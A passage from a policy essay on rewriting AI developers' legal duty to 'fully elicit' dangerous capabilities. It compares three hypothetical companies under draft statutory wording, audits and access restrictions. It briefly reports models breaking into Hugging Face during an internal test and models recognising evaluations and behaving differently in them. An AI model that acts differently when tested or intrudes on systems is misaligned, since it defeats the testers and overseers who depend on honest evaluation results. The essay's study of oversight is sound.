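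*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) provides a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts. It covers which version of the model the company tested, which safeguards were active, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, how many times they ran each test, and which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. If publishing a detail might help an attacker, the company gives it to an independent body instead, and the report includes a statement from that body. Legislators could make most of this compulsory, because a company always knows how it tested its own model.

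A checklist cannot improve the tests, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. Bexley could complete their checklist perfectly after its single afternoon of testing. A less honest company could run ten tests and report only the three with the most reassuring results. This is a reason to make companies record their planned tests before they start.

Even a full description of a test doesn't explain why the result should reassure anyone. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes that developers list and justify the assumptions behind their conclusions, and that outside experts review them. These include the assumptions that the testers have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that a model which fails the test task would also fail the real one, and that the testers have elicited the model's abilities adequately.

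Suppose a model cannot get across a simulated network of 20 computers, and the company concludes that it could not break into a water treatment plant's network. This assumes that the plant has no easier way in. A reviewer who knows these plants might notice at once that the assumption is wrong if an employee would open a convincing email attachment.

A company can hide a doubtful assumption among 200 obvious ones, or justify its elicitation with a paragraph about how experienced its staff are. This is harder if the company must say what evidence would prove each important assumption wrong. That duty would be especially awkward for Calder. It would have to lie about the engineer's warning to claim that it had no sign of a hacking ability, and a regulator can prove a lie more easily than poor judgment.

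### What a company must do while a question is open

Bexley could comply with all these reporting rules by admitting that it did not know whether its model was dangerous, and could then release the model. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that institutions rely on a claim only as far as the evidence supports it. The law can enforce this by attaching a consequence to a question a company leaves unresolved.

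Barnett and Thiergart propose that a company should have to stop development if it cannot justify its assumptions, which for high-risk systems would have to hold "with very high probability". But they also find it unclear how anyone could currently justify the assumption that testers had elicited everything a model could do when acting on its own. For dangers from models acting on their own, their rule would therefore stop every developer, including Arden, which amounts to a ban.

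As a milder consequence, a statute could require the company to restrict access to its model until it has justified its assumptions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy based mainly on the EU code, describes how such restrictions could work. The company keeps the model's weights to itself, lets vetted customers use the model first, and widens access gradually as it learns from monitoring. If an unverified user asks for advanced help with hacking, the company's system can send the request to a weaker model.

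This would change the decision at Calder. Suppose the restrictions would cost the company $40 million in sales, and the proposed tests had a 70% chance of getting them lifted. The tests would cost $10,000 and be worth an average of $28 million to Calder, so the manager would have good reason to approve them.

The manager would also have a strong reason to interpret the results generously, so someone outside the company should decide whether the question is closed. The restrictions also have to cover the company's own use of the model, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A developer can't narrow access to a model after releasing it for anyone to download. Riegler and colleagues would therefore require elicitation tests before release if the developer will have no control afterwards.

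Arden's testing was good enough on the day it released its model, but it became outdated once someone published the new scaffolding. A duty to look again would give Arden perhaps 30 days to test its model with the scaffolding, and would require it to restrict access if the attack worked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for audits. Auditors would state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings would lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer held.

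Changes to the model can also make old results unreliable. METR's sample policy calls for lighter tests, for example at each doubling of effective computing power or before the model gets new tools. A company could avoid a rule about "material" changes by splitting a large update into small ones, so the law should also set a fixed interval, such as the six months in the EU code.

The duty must not force a company to repeat its tests whenever a researcher posts a new prompt. A method would trigger new tests only when the regulator added it to its list. Serious incidents should trigger them immediately.

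### Review by someone who can see inside

The outsider who decides whether a question is closed needs more than the company's report. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest matches the best current practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

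Today's auditors could therefore catch Bexley by reading its test logs, but they might never learn about the proposal that Calder's manager refused. They would be more likely to find out if they could interview staff, which Brundage and colleagues include among the kinds of access auditors need. A rule requiring companies to record every safety test their staff propose, and the reason for any refusal, would also help.

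Companies may look for a lenient auditor. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditing firms and AI companies. They also suggest letting auditors choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate ignorance

If Arden expects a fine for failing to detect the ability, it has less reason to disclose its own mistakes when it finds them. SB 53 protects a company that made a false statement reasonably and in good faith, and a testing duty needs similar protection for a company whose tests missed something.

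Calder would try to use the same protection, since its managers did not know what the model could do. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) explains that the criminal law doctrine of willful blindness applies to a firm that is aware of a high probability of some fact and deliberately avoids confirming it. The paper cites *United States v. Jewell*, in which an American court held that deliberate avoidance could take the place of actual knowledge. It argues that a firm's choice not to run a feasible test would be evidence of willful blindness.

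The doctrine might not apply to Calder, because one engineer's worry may not amount to a high probability. Managers who knew about the doctrine could also ask their staff to raise such worries only by telephone. It is safer to make the protection depend on the work a company did, regardless of what its managers believed. The company would have to prove that it used the required methods, reported the results honestly and had good reasons for refusing any tests that its staff proposed. Of the three companies, only Arden could prove all this.

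The protection should cover fines but not compensation to the people who lost their water supply.

### "Fully elicit" rewritten

With these devices, the duty to "fully elicit the capabilities of a model" might become:

> (1) Before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company, a developer shall test it for the abilities named in the schedule, using the methods on the regulator's list at the level of effort set there, and any better method it knows of, unless it proves that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. (2) The developer shall report each result as the least that the model can do, with the test conditions, the assumptions behind its conclusions and the evidence that would prove them wrong. (3) Until an independent reviewer accepts those assumptions, the developer shall treat the model as having the tested ability and restrict access to it. (4) The developer shall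 test the model again every six months, and within 30 days of a serious incident or the addition of a new method to the list. (5) A developer that proves it has done all this, and has refused no proposed test without good reason, shall pay no penalty for an ability it missed.

The table shows how the three companies would fare as the drafter adds each part.

| Wording | Arden (diligent, surprised) | Bexley (careless) | Calder (chose not to look) | Evidence the regulator needs |
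|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fully elicit" | In breach | In breach | In breach | Someone's later discovery of the ability |
| "Adequate methods" | Complies | Probably in breach | Probably in breach | Expert opinion on what was adequate |
| Listed methods, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | Complies | In breach | In breach | The list at the time and the test records; the company must prove any excuse about cost |
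| The same, with conditions and assumptions reported | Complies | In breach, as its own report shows | In breach, and has made a false statement if it hid the warning | The report, test logs and interviews with staff |
| The same, with access restricted while questions are open | Complies if it kept the restrictions | In breach twice if it gave everyone access | In breach twice if it gave everyone access | The reviewer's decision and records of who had access |
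| The same, with a duty to look again | In breach only if it ignores the new scaffolding | In breach | In breach | The dates of the new method and the new tests |

The regulator can act against Bexley on the day of release under every wording except the original, under which it has to wait for someone to discover the ability.

A court would still have to interpret some terms in the new clause, including "grossly disproportionate" and "good reason", but most of the clause describes actions that a company either took or did not take. Company frameworks are often much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework under SB 53.

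The clause also takes a lot of work to administer, because the regulator has to maintain a list and someone has to appoint reviewers. Applying it to the many companies whose models are well behind the frontier would make little sense. Schuett and colleagues likewise reserve close oversight for developers of the most capable systems.

### Identifying all risks and knowing all uses

A duty to identify "all risks" has the same defect as a duty to elicit "fully". The final EU code fixed this by naming four risks and requiring a set process for finding others. A statute could similarly set a fixed list of sources the developer must search, and require it to keep a register of the risks it found, with its reasons for dismissing any.

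Suppose all three companies leave the same risk off their lists. Arden searched all the sources, and none mentioned it. Bexley reused last year's list, although a rival had since reported an incident of this kind. Calder's staff listed the risk, and a manager deleted it. A company might game the duty by listing 500 risks with a sentence on each, so the reviewer should be able to demand a proper analysis of any of them.

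A duty to know "all uses" is harder to fix because other people hold much of the information. Riegler and colleagues argue that the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do. A developer that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, so it has a greater duty after release than a developer that has published the weights.

The company that builds software around a model should assess the model and software together. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in which the same model completed between 20% and 80% of 89 tasks, depending on the software. It is unclear where this company fits under current EU law, because the European Commission's threshold for modifiers is based on further training, which building software around a model doesn't require.

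British law already limits responsibility for what other people do. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), Lord Jauncey said that the likelihood of a risk is important in deciding what is reasonably practicable. A company must therefore do more about a likely use than about one that is merely possible.

The rewritten duty would require a developer to test for the uses it plans or advertises, and any others that a reasonable inquiry would reveal, and to monitor use wherever it keeps control. Imagine that a gang uses all three models to phone people and impersonate their relatives. Arden monitored its service, but the gang had spread its requests over hundreds of accounts that looked ordinary. Bexley received complaints for months, but nobody read them. Calder switched off its monitoring after the first complaint.

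| Wording | Arden | Bexley | Calder | Evidence the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify all risks | In breach | In breach | In breach | A risk that the company missed |
| Assess named risks and search specified sources for others | Complies | In breach | In breach | The sources at the time, and the register with its deletions |
| Know all uses | In breach | In breach | In breach | A use that the company did not know about |
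| Test for planned and discoverable uses, and monitor where possible | Complies | In breach | In breach | Complaints, monitoring records and the decision to switch monitoring off |

Calder might claim it switched off monitoring to protect its customers' privacy. The law could accept that reason only if the company kept another way to detect serious misuse, such as automated monitoring that stores no data.

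### What better wording cannot fix

Arden complied with the rewritten duty, but its model could still take over the water plant. A duty to use the best methods protects people only as well as those methods work, and they may work badly for some dangers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading models are starting to reliably show in tests that they can use information about their own situation. This allows a model to behave differently during an evaluation. If every known method misses an ability for this reason, so will every method on the regulator's list.

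*The T.J. Hooper* does not help when developers have no method for getting the knowledge a duty requires. Hand could blame the tug owners for not having radios because working radios were on sale, but no court can require a device that nobody has invented. Restricting access to a model reduces the danger while researchers look for better methods, although the restrictions may fail.

A developer also cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, however carefully the duty is drafted. If Arden had published its weights, it would have learned of the danger by looking again, as the duty required, but it could only have warned people.

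Legislators also have to decide how much risk to accept. HSE tells its staff that harm will sometimes occur even when a company has done everything reasonably practicable, and that only stopping the activity eliminates the risk. The same is true of Arden's model. A legislature that considers the remaining risk too high would have to prohibit the release of such models, even by companies that test them as well as anyone can.
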